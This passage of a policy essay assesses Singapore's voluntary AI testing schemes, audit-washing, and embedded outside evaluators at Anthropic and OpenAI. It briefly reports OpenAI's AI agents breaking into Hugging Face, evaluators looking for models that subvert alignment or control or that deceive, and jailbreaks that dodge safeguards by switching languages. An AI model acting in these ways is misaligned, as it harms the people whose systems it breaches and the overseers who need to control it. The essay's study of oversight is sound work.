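None of the Sandbox's programmes is designed to find out what the most capable models could do if misused. The red teaming of AskMax covered illegal activities and violence, but it tested the airport's chatbot with the airport's filters in place. Somebody who wanted help with a cyberattack could use the same model elsewhere. The guide for agents comes closer, since an agent that exceeds its permissions is a small loss of control, but it too is for organisations about to deploy a particular system.

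Singapore tests some models separately, through IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red teaming challenge in which more than 50 people from nine countries tested four models: Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. They looked for cultural stereotypes in Asian languages and compared them with the models' behaviour in English, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). Singapore also helped lead a joint exercise with other countries' AI safety institutes that tested models' safeguards in 10 languages, covering violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

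This work is needed because developers train and test their models mainly in English. A safeguard that works in English but not in Malay or Telugu does little to stop a determined attacker, who can switch languages. But the challenge was about stereotypes, and neither exercise was designed to measure how much damage a model could do.

That question became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic restricted the model to selected firms. On 12 June, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) links the agreement to these concerns. IMDA and Microsoft agreed to develop tests together, including tests for different languages, to share information,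 and to explore ways to get access to frontier models for testing. TechNode Global reports that the planned research also covers AI agents.

Microsoft is useful to IMDA here, but it may not be able to provide the most important access, which is early access to unreleased frontier models. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. Testers could use those once they are on sale, but testing a model before release would presumably need its developer's consent. The agreement is also only to explore access, not to provide it.

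Anthropic signed its own memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October 2026 and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. The government has a conflict of interest as an evaluator, since its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic. Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Singapore's evaluators may therefore be unable to examine a new Anthropic model until after its release.

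## Does voluntary testing reduce risk or mainly improve reputations?

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable without reducing harm. Goodman and Tréhu (2022) warned about it in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, a study of audits of automated decision systems. They thought auditing could help hold companies to account, but that existing arrangements were not yet good enough. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* summarises their concern that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst draws attention away from harm or excuses it.

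Whether a limited test is audit-washing depends on what the company claims from it and what it does about any faults found. SoftServe's test of Changi General Hospital's tool was small, and the published case study acknowledged this. The test would become audit-washing if the hospital told patients that the tool was safe because an outside firm had tested it. A company can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since a marketing team that believes in a product can still mislead customers.

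The case against industry-shaped voluntary testing has four premises:

1. Members gain reputation cheaply.
2. Nothing obliges them to test, publish or fix anything.
3. The companies whose products are under test help to choose the tests.
4. Voluntary schemes delay or replace binding law.

Most published criticism of this kind is about voluntary schemes in general and does not mention AI Verify. How far it applies to Singapore depends on how closely those schemes resemble the Foundation's.

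### Reputation at a low price

Several members said openly that they hoped joining the foundation would improve their reputation, and its charter does not require members to test anything. So it is largely true that companies can seek a better reputation through membership without committing to much. It is harder to tell whether companies that join such schemes behave any better than those that don't.

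The best evidence comes from the chemical industry. Its main US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, in response to what *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls negative public perception. Nash compared the environmental codes of several US trade associations and found that such codes arose in industries the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. One company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, so companies have a shared interest in protecting it.

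But each company also has an interest in letting the others do the work. Lenox calls this free riding and identifies two related problems. With adverse selection, the companies with the worst records may be the most eager to join because they have the most to gain from a better reputation. With moral hazard, a company makes less effort after joining because outsiders can't see what it does.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a voluntary chemical industry scheme, reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. This is strong evidence against assuming that companies in a voluntary scheme improve faster than those outside it. It doesn't prove that joining caused the slower progress, since members may have differed from non-members in other ways. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation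 is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Under both Responsible Care and the Foundation, companies could benefit from a shared reputation without facing a real penalty for poor performance. But the chemical association was run by and for its industry, whereas a government agency owns the Foundation. State ownership doesn't make any member's product safer, and it may lead customers to assume wrongly that the government has checked the members.

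King and Lenox could compare companies because US law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases. But no law requires a company in Singapore to report how often its chatbot gives harmful answers, so their study would be hard to repeat with the Foundation's members.

Terry Yosie, speaking for the industry in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), replied that Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful schemes rely on clear, impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. The Foundation's members can negotiate in its Governing Committee, and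 it has begun to accredit outside testers. There is much less pressure, since the government said at the launch that it did not plan a general AI law at the time.

### No duty to test, publish or fix anything

The second premise is true, but companies often do things voluntarily. A better test is whether they keep promises they could break without penalty.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. These included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, which now have premier seats at the Foundation, Amazon through AWS. The 15 companies promised, among other things, to make sure that products were safe before release and to protect their models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but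 the average was only slightly over half. The average for securing model weights, the files needed to copy a model, was 17%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because it may have protected its model without disclosing how. But customers cannot rely on precautions they cannot confirm. The commitments were also more demanding than Foundation membership because they included specific duties, although these applied only to models more powerful than those then available. Foundation members have promised so little that a similar study of them would have almost nothing to score.

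Supporters can reply that the tools are open to everyone. A bank, for example, can require one of the tests in its contract with a vendor, which creates a duty without a new law. This is a real advantage over an auditor's secret method. But the code doesn't show how a particular product performed on the test, and an outsider can run Moonshot on a product only if its owner gives them access or lets the public use it.

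*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of algorithm auditors, recommended legally requiring companies to disclose key parts of audit findings so that others could review them. It also called for standard ways to report harm, a direct role for the people most likely to be harmed, and possibly accreditation for auditors. Singapore now has accreditation for testers, which helps buyers choose one but doesn't make the test findings public.

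Even compulsory audits might disappoint. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, found that their design varied widely, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms. A law that required every deployer to run Moonshot once, but let it choose its own questions and ignore the results, would formally satisfy critics of the second premise and achieve very little.

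### Companies that help to set their own tests

The government's plan gives industry influence over the tests. The World Economic Forum (2023) said IMDA and the privacy regulator would hold roundtables where companies could discuss early policy thinking with regulators. They would also hold workshops to agree on industry benchmarks, which they could pass to international standards bodies.

There is a good case for letting companies help write the tests. Few people outside the companies know how their systems fail, so a regulator that wrote tests alone might choose ones that are easy to pass or irrelevant to real products. IMDA can also overrule the committee, and critics can add their own questions to the open code.

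A reader of Moonshot's code can spot a weak fairness test, but may never notice that a test is missing for a risk no one on the committee had a reason to raise. The people most likely to raise such a risk, like rejected job applicants or patients, are not on the committee. IMDA represents the public interest to some extent, but it also exists to develop the industry.

Cunningham (1994) addressed a similar problem in *Policing Pollution*, a study of Responsible Care for Australia's Criminology Research Council, and argued for a tripartite approach that included outside groups as well as industry and government. The Foundation could do this without new legislation, for example by giving a consumer association and a hospital patients' group votes on the roadmap. The companies would still supply most of the engineering, but they would have to defend their choice of tests to people the tested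 systems might affect.

### Learning first or putting off the law

At the Foundation's launch, Singapore's government argued for waiting to legislate because a law needs something reliable to enforce. A year earlier, the Ministry of Communications and Information had called testing for trustworthiness an emerging field. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* explains that the government's 2019 Model AI Governance Framework is also voluntary and non-binding.

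The assurance pilot gave this case some support because, according to EDB, IMDA and the Foundation found that testing needed human experts at every stage. If Parliament had required a particular hallucination test in 2022, the law might now require a test that is useless for a hospital's summarising tool. Other laws still restrict companies while better tests are developed. Singapore's privacy law applies to AI systems that use personal data, and in October 2024 Parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates.

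But some AI laws don't need a precise test. A government could require companies to report serious incidents, or to keep records of the tests they choose to run, while scientists still disagree about thresholds. These requirements would also produce the evidence that Singapore says it needs.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the safety of the most capable models is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Singapore makes a similar argument, but Cotra concludes that the evidence should be open, because people can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't inspect. The organisers of Singapore's pilot didn't ask for the results, so they gave up much of what they could have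 learned about which tests find real faults.

Whether companies want the delay is a separate matter. Their record is mixed:

- Microsoft proposed in 2023 that governments license the most capable AI models.
- IBM told the US Senate the same year that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI, not the technology itself.
- Google asked the US government in March 2025 for a federal approach that would override state laws on frontier models. It also argued that deployers are often best placed to manage the risks of particular uses.
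- Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called for more AI regulation in January 2026, after reports that chatbots had encouraged suicide.

These companies support some binding rules, but they tend to favour those that suit their business. A licence for powerful models is easier for Microsoft to obtain than for a start-up, and IBM would rather sell AI under rules that apply mainly to risky uses.

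Companies can also support a law as a way of limiting regulation. Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI safety bill among a few congressional offices in 2026, and a version reached the press that October. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, defended the bill as a translation of ideas that the company had been advocating for months, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Both could be right, since a bill can impose real duties on AI companies and still leave them with fewer overall.

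The voluntary AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is the nearest regional example of a case where companies may have influenced the choice between law and guidance. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a draft to companies including Google, IBM and Meta for comment. But governments commonly consult industry, and there is no public evidence that the companies talked ASEAN out of passing a law.

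It is just as hard to show that AI Verify has delayed legislation in Singapore, because nobody knows what the government would have done without it. Voluntary schemes can also lead to law. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect, and Singapore's proposed ISO standard could give a future law a test to refer to. If Singapore's government published a date or conditions for legislating, outsiders could more easily tell whether it was learning from voluntary testing or just putting off a decision.

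### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two arrangements from late 2026 make it hard to dismiss voluntary testing altogether. Both let outsiders study frontier models from inside the companies that make them, though no law required it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

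OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

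This kind of access matters because some dangers arise before a product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Sandbox testing starts even later, after another company has built the finished model into a product.

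Outside evaluators have also published conclusions that a company might not welcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The findings led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In that case, voluntary testing added to the pressure for binding law, contrary to the fourth premise.

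Readers still have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. The Foundation could do something similar with little effort by having Sandbox case studies state whether the deployer had removed anything that mattered to the tester's conclusions.

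The companies' control goes further than redaction. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised them editorial independence. The companies also choose their own evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, a critic of the arrangement, points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, as METR acknowledges, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

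OpenAI has already given evaluators less access than it promised, without facing a legal penalty. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that evaluators would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that under the November terms, only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

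Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison helps distinguish the evaluators' access to information from their power to act.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | What they publish | What they can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's Sandbox | A deployer's application | A case study or report, often without scores | Recommend changes |
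| METR at Anthropic | Internal models, tools and information | Their own reports, with redactions | Publish a warning |
| OpenAI's assessors | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Their own reports, within agreed limits | Publish a warning |
| US bank examiners | Internal systems and staff | Little, since most examination findings are confidential | Order the bank to change or stop |

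Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入"银行式监管"* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, said that bank supervisors can restrict a bank's growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it. She thought an evaluator without these powers was much like an internal compliance department. She also admitted that bank supervisors had failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accused them of being too close to the banks. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security firm XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but thought they could make a company take an informed decision before release.

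Much of the weakness of the Foundation's testing therefore comes from the terms on which companies take part. Singapore could change these without passing a law. It could ask volunteers for wider access, agree in advance on what the tester may publish, and require companies to respond publicly to each serious fault. Some companies would refuse, and their refusals would be informative if the Foundation published them.

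Voluntary testing is still limited because the companies that most need it can stay away, and those that take part can leave when the findings start to cost them money. For a shop's chatbot, that weakness may be worth accepting in order to learn how to test. It is a poor arrangement for a model that could help attackers break into a power grid, because one developer's refusal could put everyone who relies on the grid at risk.
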